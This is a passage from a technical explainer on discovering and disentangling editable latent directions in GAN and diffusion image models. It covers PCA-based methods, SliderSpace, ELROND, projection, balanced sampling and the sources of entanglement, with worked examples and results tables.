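J has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns, or about 6.4 billion entries, so Haas and colleagues avoided computing it. They started with k random vectors and repeatedly multiplied them by JᵀJ, using automatic differentiation to compute the products without storing J. After each round, they made the vectors perpendicular to one another. The multiplication stretches each vector most along the strongest singular directions, so the set converges to the top k.

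With this method, Haas and colleagues found directions that open and close the eyes, raise the eyebrows and move the mouth. The directions come from a single image at a single step, but they had similar effects when the researchers applied them at all steps and to other faces. This is some evidence that a direction can keep its meaning from step to step.

A user can also draw a mask over part of the image, such as the mouth. Multiplying the predicted noise by the mask before taking derivatives limits the search to changes in that region. The user still doesn't need to specify what change to look for.

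### Naming h-space vectors with prompts

In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) used h-space without PCA, because a person has to interpret each principal direction. They gave the model a written prompt and recorded the resulting activations, so every vector came with a description. Subtracting the vector for "a portrait of a man" from the one for "a portrait of a woman" gave a gender direction, which they used to edit pictures of a king, a farmer and a scientist.

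They also found that raw activations depend heavily on the denoising step. To avoid this, they fitted the model with an add-on that predicts the finished image in a single step, and kept only the activations from that first prediction.

Zeng and colleagues used these vectors to study stereotypes. For each of ten professions, they compared a neutral prompt with a male and a female version:

Δ = d(h_female, h_neutral) − d(h_male, h_neutral),

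where d is the cosine distance. A positive value means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male version. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, teachers scored about zero, and a classifier judged 58 percent of the images from the neutral prompt to show women. Pilots scored highest, with 2 percent women. Across the ten professions, the figures that Zeng and colleagues report give a correlation of about −0.86 between Δ and the share of women.

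This approach is limited to prompts that someone has already written, whereas PCA can reveal a property that nobody was looking for. Zeng and colleagues partly overcame this limit by clustering the vectors for 24,700 food captions. Most clusters were types of dish, but the pictures in one had only a square plate in common, and another contained pictures of rectangular plates.

SCALEX, like the rest of the h-space work, depends on the narrow middle layer of a U-Net. Newer models such as FLUX use transformers, which have no such layer.

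### SliderSpace: components of CLIP features

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, took their vectors from outside the generator, so the method also works on FLUX. They used CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, which turns an image into a list of features that reflect its content. The method starts from a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster":

1. Generate about 5,000 images from the prompt with different random noise.
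2. At each denoising step, estimate the finished image and compute its CLIP features φ.
3. Run PCA on the features to get the components v.
4. For each component, train an adapter that changes the features in the direction v when it is switched on.

An adapter is a small addition to the network's weights. A layer with weight matrix W becomes W + aBA, where a is the slider position. In the smallest version, B is a single column and A is a single row, so a layer with a million weights needs only 2,000 new numbers.

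The training loss for each adapter is 1 − cos(Δφ, v), where Δφ is the adapter's change to the features. If v = (1, 0) and Δφ = (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. A change twice as large, (6, 8), has the same loss. Training therefore controls the direction of the change but not its size, and the slider positions are no longer standard deviations as they were in GANSpace.

The main experiments used SDXL-DMD, a "distilled" version of the text-to-image model SDXL that needs only four steps. Distilled models are fast, but their images for any one prompt tend to look alike. Gandikota and colleagues generated pictures with three randomly chosen sliders switched on, and asked people to compare them with pictures made without sliders. These are the percentages of comparisons that SliderSpace won:

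| Compared with | More diverse | More useful | More creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD | 72.4 | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| SDXL-DMD with prompts expanded by a language model | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| SDXL | 65.3 | 61.2 | 59.2 |

The slider images also varied more than those from the unmodified SDXL-DMD according to DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. In a separate test on everyday scenes, 64 general-purpose sliders lowered the FID of SDXL-DMD from 15.52 to 12.12, close to the original SDXL's 11.72. For artistic styles, people found the slider images about as diverse as images prompted with artists' names, choosing them as more diverse in 54 percent of comparisons and as more useful in 63 percent.

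These results show that the sliders add variety, but not that each slider changes only one thing. They also leave open how much of the gain comes from PCA, since adapters trained towards random CLIP directions might also make the pictures more varied. In *RankT2I*, Allada and Yanardag (2026) looked at individual sliders and found some overlap. In one set of landscapes, the third and fourth sliders both seemed to add rows to a field of grass. On FLUX, the sliders for cityscapes and ancient ruins mainly changed the colour tone. They were promoting a rival method, but the overlap is plausible because two directions can be perpendicular in CLIP's features and still produce changes that look alike to a person.

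### ELROND: components of gradients

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, looked for directions in the prompt. A text-to-image model turns each word into a vector called an embedding, which has 2,048 entries in SDXL. The method asks how the embedding of a word such as "cat" would have to change for one picture of a cat to become more like another:

1. Generate 10,000 images from the prompt "A picture of a cat".
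2. Pick two of them, add noise to the first, and have the network predict the clean image f.
3. Compute the squared error ‖f − z‖², where z is the second image.
4. Backpropagate this error to the embedding of "cat". The result is a gradient g, which says how a small change to each entry would affect the error.
5. Repeat for 10,000 pairs, and run PCA on the gradients.

To edit a picture, the user adds a multiple of one component to the word's embedding. The user can edit each word separately in a prompt with two subjects, such as a monster and a car, though strong edits to one subject sometimes also change the other.

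If J is the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to the embedding, then

g = 2Jᵀ(f − z).

Multiplying by Jᵀ removes every part of the difference that changing the word cannot produce. If J were the same for every pair, the covariance matrix of the gradients would be 4JᵀDJ, where D is the covariance matrix of the image differences. If D were also isotropic, the components would be the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, the directions of greatest effect. Otherwise, PCA favours changes that are both common among the model's own pictures and easy to produce by changing the word.

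For the large models, Skierś and colleagues computed gradients only at the highest noise level, partly to save time and partly because the prompt has the most influence there. Very little of the first image survives that much noise, so the gradient probably reflects how the second image differs from the model's average picture for the prompt more than how it differs from the first image.

### Testing the gradients on simple shapes

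Nobody knows the correct directions for "cat", so Skierś and colleagues first tested the method on a small model of coloured shapes. Squares varied only in colour (red, green or blue), triangles in colour and size, and circles in colour, size and position. The model received this information as a vector in a 64-dimensional space, so the researchers knew which subspace the method should find.

| Shape | True dimension | Estimated dimension | Recall | Precision |
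|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

Recall is the share of the true subspace that lies within the recovered one, and precision is the reverse. A random three-dimensional subspace would have an average recall of 3/64, or about 0.05, so these scores are very good.

The low precision for circles comes from the two extra dimensions. Skierś and colleagues found that moving the input along them changed the picture 6 to 9 times as much as moving it along random directions. The model had therefore learned to respond to inputs that match no factor in its training data. Its training inputs covered only nine of the 64 dimensions, and nothing in training determined how it should respond to the rest.

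The test checks the subspace and not the individual axes. If the columns of U are the components, both scores depend only on the projection UUᵀ. Rotating the components by any matrix R gives

(UR)(UR)ᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ,

so the scores stay the same. For squares, three axes that each changed a mixture of red, green and blue would score exactly as well as one axis per colour. The results show that PCA found the right three-dimensional space, but not that any component corresponds to a single factor, and it is a separate question whether a model has one correct set of axes at all.

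Skierś and colleagues checked single attributes in the raw gradients, before PCA. Over 100 pairs of circles, they correlated the gradient's movement along each true direction with the difference in that attribute. The correlations ranged from 0.37 for green to 0.74 for horizontal position, so the gradients carry information about separate attributes, mixed with a lot of noise. For this test and the subspace test, they used gradients from many noise levels, more than they used for the large models.

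### Results on SDXL

On the large models, Skierś and colleagues compared the directions they discovered with random ones of the same length. For cats, the average DreamSim distance between the original and edited pictures was 0.230 along the discovered directions and 0.068 along random ones. For monsters, the distances were 0.288 and 0.095, and the ratio was also about three to one for cars, dogs and people. The embedding is much more sensitive in the discovered directions on average, but some of them had almost no effect, and others added chaotic textures.

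Anand and colleagues, who took their directions from the attention weights, object that directions computed from samples depend on those samples. Skierś and colleagues tested this by computing components from two separate sets of 5,000 images, with 25,000 gradients per set. The two subspaces overlapped by 93 percent, which largely answers the objection for the subspace but doesn't show whether the individual components were stable. The main experiments also used only 10,000 gradients, although Skierś and colleagues recommend 30,000 based on the same analysis.

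The most informative comparison concerns the lack of variety in SDXL-DMD. Skierś and colleagues added three random directions to each prompt and measured how closely the resulting images matched those of the original SDXL. They tried PCA and also a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each gradient from a few entries in a learned dictionary of directions. These are the FID scores, where lower is better:

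| | Sparse autoencoder | PCA | SliderSpace | Unmodified SDXL-DMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 26.35 | 26.57 | 31.80 | 37.55 |
| Cat | 19.94 | 23.60 | 21.69 | 38.79 |
| Dog | 25.13 | 32.95 | 38.25 | 50.25 |
| Monster | 99.63 | 107.46 | 136.89 | 103.95 |
| Person | 38.90 | 47.35 | 41.52 | 86.94 |

The sparse autoencoder was best for every concept. PCA did better than SliderSpace on cars, dogs and monsters but worse on cats and people. On monsters, both PCA and SliderSpace did worse than the unmodified model, so adding their directions made the pictures less like SDXL's.

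Forty participants made 764 comparisons between images from the PCA version and those from SliderSpace, SDXL or SDXL-DMD, and significantly preferred the PCA version for diversity and creativity. A vision-language model labelled the concept itself as the main difference between paired images in 96.7 percent of pairs for PCA and 94.0 percent for SliderSpace, a gap of only eight pairs in 300. It also rated the accompanying changes to composition, background and style as larger for PCA.

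### PCA and sparse autoencoders

PCA describes every gradient with the same perpendicular components, whereas a sparse autoencoder can use different directions for different gradients. The autoencoder in ELROND has a dictionary of 2,048 directions and uses 32 of them for each gradient. The directions don't have to be perpendicular, so "armoured" and "medieval" could each have one even if the two overlap.

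Separate measures of coverage and fidelity show a trade-off between the methods. PCA's images covered more of SDXL's range for four of the five concepts. For dogs, coverage was 0.72 with PCA, 0.61 with the sparse autoencoder and 0.21 in the unmodified model. The sparse autoencoder's images were more faithful to SDXL for four concepts and equally faithful for the fifth.

Skierś and colleagues attribute the sparse autoencoder's better FID to its dictionary, which has more entries where gradients are common. Random draws from the dictionary therefore roughly follow the model's own distribution.

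Their sampling of the components may also have put PCA at a disadvantage. They kept between 65 and 95 components per concept, drew three at random and gave them all the same strength. A component that barely passed the threshold therefore counted as much as the first one. Scaling each component by its standard deviation, as GANSpace does, would have followed the gradients' distribution more closely. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from PCA itself.

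The number of directions the sparse autoencoder finds also depends on an arbitrary choice, the size of its dictionary. For monsters, 1,497 entries were in use with a dictionary of 2,048, but 9,228 were in use with a dictionary of 65,536. The number of directions is therefore not a count of the ways in which monsters vary.

Evidence from language models is also mixed, and it is only indirect evidence about images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites a benchmark in which PCA did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at steering a model and detecting concepts. In some tests of locating where a model handles a concept, PCA did better than sparse autoencoders, though it generally still trailed simple supervised methods.

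*CASL* (2026) brings supervision into h-space. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the U-Net's activations, then a linear map that connects selected entries to human-named concepts.

### Whether outside features distort the axes

Skierś and colleagues object that SliderSpace's axes reflect CLIP rather than the generator. CLIP's features may not capture some differences that the generator can produce, or may separate changes that the generator cannot make independently. As evidence, they followed a straight path through SDXL's embeddings from "Person" to "Old person". The people in the pictures aged smoothly, but the pictures' CLIP features followed a strongly bent path. Across 700 paths between different concepts, the distance between the endpoints in CLIP's features averaged only 17 percent of the path's length, and the average cosine between consecutive steps was −0.47.

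The negative cosine suggests that these paths zigzag. On a smooth curve, neighbouring steps point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine is close to 1. If the features barely moved and each image only added an independent random error e, consecutive steps would be e₂ − e₁ and e₃ − e₂. These share e₂ with opposite signs, so their cosine would be about −0.5. The measured value is close to this, so much of the irregularity may be jitter between neighbouring images, which need not change the principal components of 5,000 images very much. The experiment shows that equal steps in the embedding are not equal steps in CLIP, but it is weaker evidence that CLIP arranges the variations along different axes.

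Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that an encoder brings in biases from its training data. They also tried DINO-v2, which was trained on images alone, and FaceNet, a face-recognition network. DINO-v2 gave about the same overall diversity as CLIP, with differences from concept to concept, though its axes may not have been the same. FaceNet gave finer control over faces, which suggests that the choice of encoder affects which changes PCA finds.

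ELROND also has some outside influences. SDXL's word embeddings come from two CLIP text encoders, and the squared error in step 3 is a choice about which differences between images count. But ELROND's gradients pass through the generator, which removes changes that the word cannot produce. SliderSpace has no such filter at the PCA stage, and it then trains new weights to produce each change. ELROND's directions are therefore better evidence of how a word affects the unmodified model's images. Someone who mainly wants useful sliders may reasonably prefer features that match what people notice.

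When each method had about 75 minutes on four graphics cards, ELROND produced more varied images than SliderSpace for four of five concepts, though the difference for dogs was tiny. ELROND's images matched the prompt slightly less well for four of the five.

Many recent editing methods start from a change that the user has named. *FlowSlider* (Endo, Hao and Sumi, 2026) takes a pair of prompts, such as one for autumn and one for winter, and scales only the part of each update that comes from the difference in wording. *RankT2I* (Allada and Yanardag) uses a vision-language model to propose a long list of edits, then ranks them by how well the image model can carry them out.

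## Why one direction changes several things at once

Researchers have computed directions from samples, weights and gradients, and every method returns some that change several factors at once. In the face model, for example, the component v₁ turns the head and also changes the person's apparent gender. Sometimes the model cannot separate such properties, but PCA can also mix factors that the generator represents separately.

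### What counts as entanglement

Let f_i(w) be the amount of factor i in the image that the generator makes from the code w, such as the age of a face in years. A move of length a along a unit vector v changes it by

Δ_i = f_i(w + a·v) − f_i(w).

The direction v is entangled at w if Δ_i is non-zero for more than one factor. A small side effect nearly always remains, so in practice researchers compare its size with the size of the intended change.

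For a small step, Δ_i is about a·(g_i·v), where g_i is the gradient of f_i, the direction in which factor i grows fastest. A direction that changes only age must therefore be perpendicular to the gradient of every other factor, but not to the gradient of age.

Whether a direction changes one factor or several depends on how we list the factors. A direction that ages a face and adds wrinkles counts as entangled if we list wrinkles separately from age, but may count as clean if we treat them as part of age.

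Two perpendicular directions can still change the same factor. Suppose that age equals w₁ and that the size of a person's glasses equals w₁ + w₂. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both change the glasses, and (1, 0) also changes age. The direction that changes only age is (1, −1), because it leaves w₁ + w₂ unchanged, and the direction that changes only the glasses is (0, 1). These two directions meet at 135 degrees, so PCA cannot return both, because it returns only perpendicular directions.

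PCA always produces uncorrelated coordinates, but a principal component can still be entangled, so that moving its slider changes several things in the picture at once. Correlation describes which slider positions tend to occur together in a collection of codes, not what moving one slider does to the picture.

Statistical independence is a stronger condition, but it also concerns only the codes. Härkönen and colleagues found that any two principal coordinates in the face model are almost independent, yet v₁ is still entangled.

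### Two correlated factors

A small example shows how PCA can mix factors that have separate axes. Suppose the first entry of a code controls only age and the second controls only the size of the glasses. Both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6, because older people in the training photographs wear glasses more often. The covariance matrix is

C = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]].

Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (1.6, 1.6), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.4, −0.4). The principal components are therefore (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1.6, and (1, −1)/√2, with variance 0.4.

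A move of one standard deviation along the first component has length √1.6, about 1.26, and raises each entry by 0.89. The face gets older and the glasses get bigger by equal amounts. Along the second component, the face gets older while the glasses shrink. Neither component changes age alone, although this generator has a direction that does, (1, 0). PCA does not return that direction because the codes have a variance of only 1 along it, compared with 1.6 along the first component.

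The correlation does not have to be strong. For any correlation ρ,

C(1, 1) = (1 + ρ)(1, 1) and C(1, −1) = (1 − ρ)(1, −1),

so the components are the same for every value of ρ except zero. Only their variances depend on it. With ρ = 0.6, the direction (1, 1) explains 80 percent of the variance. With ρ = 0.01, it explains 50.5 percent and mixes the two factors just as evenly. With a negative ρ, the order of the components is reversed. At exactly zero the two variances are equal, and every direction in the plane qualifies as a component.

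An even mixture in the images is therefore no evidence of a strong correlation between the factors. It does require equal variances, though. In general, if the variances are p and q and the covariance is c, the first component makes an angle θ with the first axis, where

tan 2θ = 2c/(p − q).

Suppose age has variance 4 and glasses have variance 1. A correlation of 0.01 between them tilts the component only 0.4 degrees away from the age axis, too little to notice. A correlation of 0.6 tilts it by 19 degrees. Moving one standard deviation along that component changes age by 0.99 of its own standard deviation and glasses by 0.70 of theirs, so the component still changes both attributes substantially.

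### Where the mixing comes from

The example combines two causes, a correlation in the training images and a method that selects directions by their variance. Several of the side effects in GANSpace seem to come from similar correlations. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, while more family-oriented cars appeared in woods or city streets. Härkönen and colleagues suggest that the model learned this from the usual backgrounds in car advertisements. Turning a dog's head often opened its mouth, perhaps because the two go together in portraits of dogs. At the male extreme of one gender edit, a microphone seemed to appear in front of the person. These effects remained even in edits applied to only some of the model's layers.

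Measurements on faces support the explanation. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used classifiers to score real and generated portraits for five attributes. In ProgGAN's training photographs, gender, age and glasses were strongly correlated with one another, while pose and smile were nearly independent of the rest. The correlations in ProgGAN's generated images were very close to these. Smile and gender were uncorrelated in ProgGAN's training set but correlated in FFHQ, which was used to train StyleGAN.

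In *SC2GAN*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) generated 500,000 portraits with StyleGAN2. For each attribute, they averaged the pixels of the 1,000 portraits that a classifier most confidently assigned to it. The averages showed strong correlations between attributes. For example, men with lipstick and women with beards were rare.

PCA adds to the mixing because it combines properties that vary together into one component. In the face model, applying component v₀ at all layers mainly changes gender, while applying it only at layer 8 produces the edit that Härkönen and colleagues call "makeup". The component contains both changes, but the generator can still make them separately.

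A nonlinear generator can entangle two factors even when they are uncorrelated. Suppose age equals w₁ and the size of the glasses equals w₂ + w₁², where w₁ and w₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve centred on zero. Age and glasses size are uncorrelated because w₁ is symmetric around zero, which makes it uncorrelated with w₁². But a move along w₁ still changes both factors. Moving w₁ from 0 to either 2 or −2 increases the size of the glasses by 4.

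GANSpace also reports "disallowed combinations", which show this nonlinearity more directly. The "wrinkles" edit, E(v₂₀, 6), made adult faces look older but had no significant effect on a child's face. Edits for makeup and lipstick worked on female faces but had little or no effect on male ones. In a grid with masculinity on one axis and age on the other, every combination worked except a masculine child.

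In a linear generator, a given step adds the same change to every image, so an edit could not work on adults and fail on children. These cases therefore require a nonlinear generator. The nonlinearity may come from the training photographs, which presumably include very few wrinkled children, so the causes of entanglement are not fully separate. Many edits still work well from any starting point, and head rotation succeeded on every head that Härkönen and colleagues tested.

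### Why the row of images cannot show the cause

Three very different models can produce almost the same traversal:

| Model | Age | Size of glasses | Direction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate axes, correlated codes | w₁ | w₂ | (1, 1) |
| One shared axis | w₁ | w₁ | (1, 0) |
| Curved response | w₁ | w₂ + w₁² | (1, 0), starting from w₁ = 0.5 |

In each case, a short row of images shows a face that gets older while its glasses grow by about the same amount. If age and glasses have separate axes, a different direction would change age without changing the glasses. If they share one axis, the model has no way to do this. If the response is curved, a curved path could keep the glasses constant as the face ages.

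Telling these three models apart requires evidence from outside the traversal. If another direction from the same starting code changes age alone, the generator can separate the factors. If ordinary random samples include many young people with glasses and old people without them, the two factors cannot share a single axis. If the side effect changes size or reverses between starting codes, the response is nonlinear. Counting combinations in the training images would show whether the factors were correlated there, and such a correlation may be the origin of any of the three. Härkönen and colleagues offer their explanations for the cars and dogs as plausible guesses, which such a count could test.

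Chen and colleagues provide some of this evidence for age and glasses in StyleGAN2. They used layer-wise edits to make pictures of combinations that the model rarely produces, such as old people without glasses. They then searched W space and found single codes that faithfully reproduced these pictures when fed to all layers. W space therefore contains the rare combinations, so a direction that always adds glasses with age reflects the rarity of these combinations more than the model's inability to generate them.

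### Measuring side effects

Researchers usually measure an edit's effects by scoring images with classifiers before and after it. The average changes form a matrix with one row for each direction and one column for each factor. The diagonal entries are the intended changes, and the off-diagonal entries are the side effects.

Shen and colleagues did this with 2,000 images from ProgGAN. Their direction for glasses raised the age score by 0.19, while their direction for age raised the glasses score by only 0.08. It looks as if glasses affect age more than age affects glasses, but most of the difference comes from the units. In their linear model, moving a distance α along the unit direction n_i changes score j by

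α·λ_j·(n_i·n_j),

where λ_j is how fast score j responds. The product n_i·n_j is the same both ways round, but λ_j is not. The age direction raised the age score by 0.50, and the glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.24. Dividing each side effect by the intended change in the same column gives 0.38 and 0.33, which are nearly equal.

The conference version of Oldfield's *Tensor Component Analysis for Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs* uses such a matrix to compare four methods on ProgGAN. The activations in an early layer form a three-dimensional block of channels, rows and columns. GANSpace flattens this block into one long vector before running PCA, while tensor component analysis computes separate components for the channels, rows and columns. A channel component adds the same change at every position, so it tends to affect colour and style. Row and column components depend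 on position, so they tend to affect geometry. A regression then maps each component back to z, as in GANSpace.

For each method, Oldfield picked a direction for hair colour, one for pitch (nodding) and one for yaw (turning sideways), and edited 100 random faces along each. Microsoft's face-analysis service scored the images. Longer moves cause larger side effects, so Oldfield adjusted the distances until the intended changes were as similar as possible across methods. The average absolute changes for two of the methods were:

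| Method and direction | Hair colour | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace, hair colour | 0.49 | 4.6° | 6.4° |
| GANSpace, pitch | 0.42 | 9.4° | 7.2° |
| GANSpace, yaw | 0.21 | 5.2° | 26.7° |
| Tensor, hair colour | 0.53 | 4.1° | 3.5° |
| Tensor, pitch | 0.10 | 9.7° | 2.6° |
| Tensor, yaw | 0.13 | 4.5° | 26.0° |

GANSpace's pitch direction changed hair colour almost as much as its hair direction did. Oldfield computed one number per method by scaling each column and averaging the off-diagonal entries, which measure how much each direction changes attributes other than its target. The averages were 0.26 for the tensor method, 0.39 for SeFa, 0.47 for GANSpace and 0.48 for Voynov and Babenko's method.

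The published scores match a calculation that divides each column by its largest entry. For three of the methods, that entry is always the intended change. But Voynov and Babenko's yaw direction changed pitch by 8.0 degrees, while their pitch direction changed it by only 5.4. Dividing by the intended change instead would raise their score to about 0.60.

None of the scores would reach zero even for perfect directions. Absolute changes cannot cancel out, so random errors in the pitch estimates count as side effects. Pitch changed by at least 3.8 degrees in every off-diagonal entry for all four methods, and some of that is probably noise. The large difference in hair colour, 0.42 against 0.10, is harder to explain as noise.

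Chen and colleagues dealt with the distance problem differently, using a measure called Attribute Dependency. They started from images near a classifier's decision boundary and moved each one nine steps. At every step, they recorded the change in the target score and the average change in the other scores, each divided by its standard deviation. They then grouped the steps by how much the target had changed. This makes it possible to compare two methods at, for example, the same amount of ageing, even if one moves the code farther.

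#### When people rate the images

Human ratings can pick up changes that are missing from the list of factors. A matrix with columns for hair, pitch and yaw has no entry for a microphone. In the user study from *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, the average ratings from 25 people, out of 5, were:

| | Disentangled | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 2.46 | 3.45 |
| SeFa | 2.91 | 3.26 |
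| Single style channels | 4.32 | 4.20 |

GANSpace scored below SeFa on disentanglement but above it on meaning. People can evidently recognise a meaningful change, such as a face growing older, even when other things change with it.

The size of the gap between single channels and the other methods should be treated with some caution. The researchers tried SeFa on several ranges of layers and kept the one with the most diverse and meaningful results, but ran GANSpace with its default settings, apparently without a similar search. A single style channel is also one of more than 9,000, so it has less scope to change many things. They also note that complex edits such as ageing need several channels, including those for white hair, wrinkles and glasses.

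#### Correlations in the classifiers

The classifiers also learned from photographs whose attributes are correlated. Shen and colleagues trained theirs on CelebA, a labelled collection of celebrity portraits. Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021) did the same in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls* and found strong correlations among the collection's attributes. A classifier trained on such labels may treat glasses as evidence of age. If its age score equals the true age plus 0.3 times the size of the glasses, an edit that changes only the glasses will appear to raise age by 0.3 per unit of glasses size. The same error can hide a real side effect, for example if the face gets younger as the glasses grow.

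In both studies, the same kind of classifier also labelled the images the researchers used to compute their directions, so a direction that follows the classifier's mistakes can score well in the test. Raters not involved in the labelling, or images with known factors, provide a more independent check.

### Restricting the layers

Layer-wise edits can separate factors that different layers of the generator control. It is difficult to test how well they do this with photographs, but *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano, 2026) introduces a collection of images in which every factor is known. It contains 10,080 painting-like pictures of objects, one for each combination of 20 shapes, 4 illuminations, 7 levels of gloss, 6 colours and 3 artistic styles, so the factors are uncorrelated.

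In an earlier collection, artists had painted a separate reference sphere for each level of gloss, so the brushstrokes varied with the gloss. In a preliminary experiment, the model showed signs of grouping pictures by brushstroke rather than by gloss. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues therefore extracted one brushstroke pattern per style and applied it at every gloss level, so that the brushstrokes no longer varied with the gloss.

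They trained a StyleGAN2 model on the new pictures without labels, and an encoder that finds a separate code for each of the generator's 16 layers. For each layer, they calculated how much information the code gives about one factor when the others are already known, then subtracted the amount that shuffled labels would give by chance.

| Factor | Layers with the most information |
|---|---|
| Shape and illumination | 0–5 |
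| Gloss | 6 |
| Artistic style | 8 |
| Colour | 9–15 |

Layer 6 affects gloss and little else. A linear model that used only the code at this layer predicted the gloss ranking of new pictures with a rank correlation of 0.97. In traversals, moves at the early, middle and late layers changed the properties expected from the table. A user can therefore change gloss at layer 6 with little effect on colour.

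In the same table, shape and illumination share layers 0 to 5, so choosing a range of layers cannot separate them. An edit within those layers still needs a direction that changes one and not the other. The balanced collection is a favourable case, and the researchers did not use PCA to find their directions.

Some factors need changes at many layers at once. When Chen and colleagues tried to age a child's face by editing only selected layers, the edit did not add glasses, but it also did not produce sagging cheeks or drooping eyelids. Editing all layers could produce these, but might also introduce correlated changes.

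### Projecting one direction out of another

Suppose v₁ is a direction for age that also adds glasses, and v₂ is a unit vector for glasses. Shen and colleagues remove the shared part by subtraction:

v₁′ = v₁ − (v₁·v₂)v₂.

The new direction, v₁′, is perpendicular to v₂. If the glasses score is linear and v₂ is its gradient, moving along v₁′ leaves the glasses unchanged.

This fits the random input z particularly well because z is isotropic, so the correlation between two linear scores equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees. Projecting the glasses direction v₂ out of the age direction v₁ then gives v₁ − 0.6v₂, which has length 0.8. Rescaled to length 1, it changes age 0.8 times as fast as v₁ and leaves the glasses unchanged. With a correlation of 0.95, it would change age only 0.31 times as fast. Chen and colleagues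 find that when attributes are strongly correlated, the projected direction often barely changes its target.

Doubinsky and colleagues tested projection on ProgGAN with four attributes. The plain glasses direction also made people look older and more male. These are the sizes of the score changes, along with those for the balanced sampling method that they proposed:

| | Glasses | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
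| Plain direction | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| After projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Projection cut the side effects by about two thirds and weakened the intended change by almost a third. Age was harder to isolate. Its plain direction changed the gender score by 0.31 and the age score by only 0.15. Projection reduced these changes to 0.11 and 0.13, so the gender change was still nearly as large as the age change.

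Principal components are already perpendicular to one another, so projecting one out of another changes nothing. Projection helps only if someone supplies a direction for the unwanted factor. In the example with correlated factors, projecting the glasses axis (0, 1) out of the component (1, 1)/√2 leaves the direction (1, 0), which changes only age. But finding the glasses axis requires labels, which PCA was supposed to make unnecessary.

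Projection fails for a different reason in W space. Shen and colleagues found that nearly all their directions in W were already perpendicular, so the subtraction barely changed them, and age and glasses remained entangled. The researchers suggest that linear classifiers may not find accurate directions in W, and that nonlinear classifiers could do better.

Chen and colleagues object more generally that projection removes only linear correlation. In the curved generator, for example, the size of the glasses equals w₂ + w₁². At w₁ = 0, the gradient for age is (1, 0) and the gradient for glasses is (0, 1). These are perpendicular, so projection subtracts nothing, but a move of 2 along (1, 0) still enlarges the glasses by 4. Recalculating the gradients along the way would help. At w₁ = 1, the glasses gradient is (2, 1), and projection gives a direction along (1, −2), which keeps the glasses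 constant for a small step. But the result is a curved path instead of a single direction for the whole space.

### Balancing the sample

Doubinsky and colleagues balance the sample before computing a direction. They generate up to a million images, label each one with a classifier, and discard uncertain cases. Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 possible combinations. They repeatedly pick a combination at random, then an image that has it, until they have 1,000 images with all combinations about equally common. The direction for glasses is the average latent code of the images with glasses minus the average for those without.

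In the correlated example, suppose the labels record only whether each factor is above or below its average. In an ordinary sample, the average code for old faces minus the average for young ones points along (1, 0.6), because older people also tend to have bigger glasses. Balancing the four combinations of age and glasses size reduces the glasses component, so the direction becomes about (1, 0.25).

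Some entanglement remains because the labels are coarse. Among people with bigger-than-average glasses, old people still have bigger glasses than young ones. Finer labels would reduce this but would also divide the sample into more groups.

Rare combinations of attributes limit the method. Each additional attribute doubles the number of groups, so ten attributes give 1,024 groups and twenty give more than a million. Generating more images helps slowly, because the model rarely produces the missing combinations. When a group runs out of images, the program can skip the group or reuse its images. Doubinsky and colleagues found that performance then declined gradually, and that it declined less when the program reused images.

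In the W space of the full-size StyleGAN model, balancing gave about the same results as the plain directions, which already had few side effects by this measure. Chen and colleagues had less success with StyleGAN2, where balancing the sample reduced some of the entanglement but produced a direction that made faces unnaturally dark. They attribute this to poor training in the sparse regions of W space. They also point out that the few available examples may lie close to the boundary between old and young, where they do little to correct the direction.

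SC2GAN therefore creates the missing examples:

1. Learn a direction, such as age, from ordinary codes in W space.
2. Apply it at selected layers to make images with rare combinations, such as old people without glasses.
3. For each image, search for a single w that reproduces it.
4. Add these codes to the sample and learn the direction again.

The new direction works at all layers, so it can age the whole face. Chen and colleagues tested the procedure with two ways of learning directions, InterFaceGAN's linear classifiers and a gradient-based method. Both produced fewer side effects for all the attributes tested. The weak point is that step 2 needs a layer-wise edit that already separates the factors well enough to produce the rare images. Someone also has to know in advance which factors to separate.

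Balancing helps these methods because they use a label to identify the factor. PCA uses no labels, and perfect balance in the correlated example would make the variance equal in every direction, so PCA could not single one out.

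## Whether a model has true axes to find

Projection and balanced sampling both require someone to name the unwanted factor first. An unsupervised method could separate factors without being told what they are only if something in the codes or the images singles out one set of them. Statisticians call factors identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from their order and scale.

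### Equal eigenvalues

If two components have the same eigenvalue, every direction in the plane they span is an eigenvector, so PCA determines the plane but not the axes within it. This would happen with age and glasses if they were uncorrelated.

When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the axes exist but depend on the sample. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances p and q, their covariance in a sample of n codes typically misses zero by about √(pq/n). The formula tan 2θ = 2c/(p − q) then gives the resulting tilt of the first component:

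| True variances | 1,000 codes | 1,000,000 codes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2.6° | 0.1° |
| 1.02 and 1 | 36° | 2.9° |

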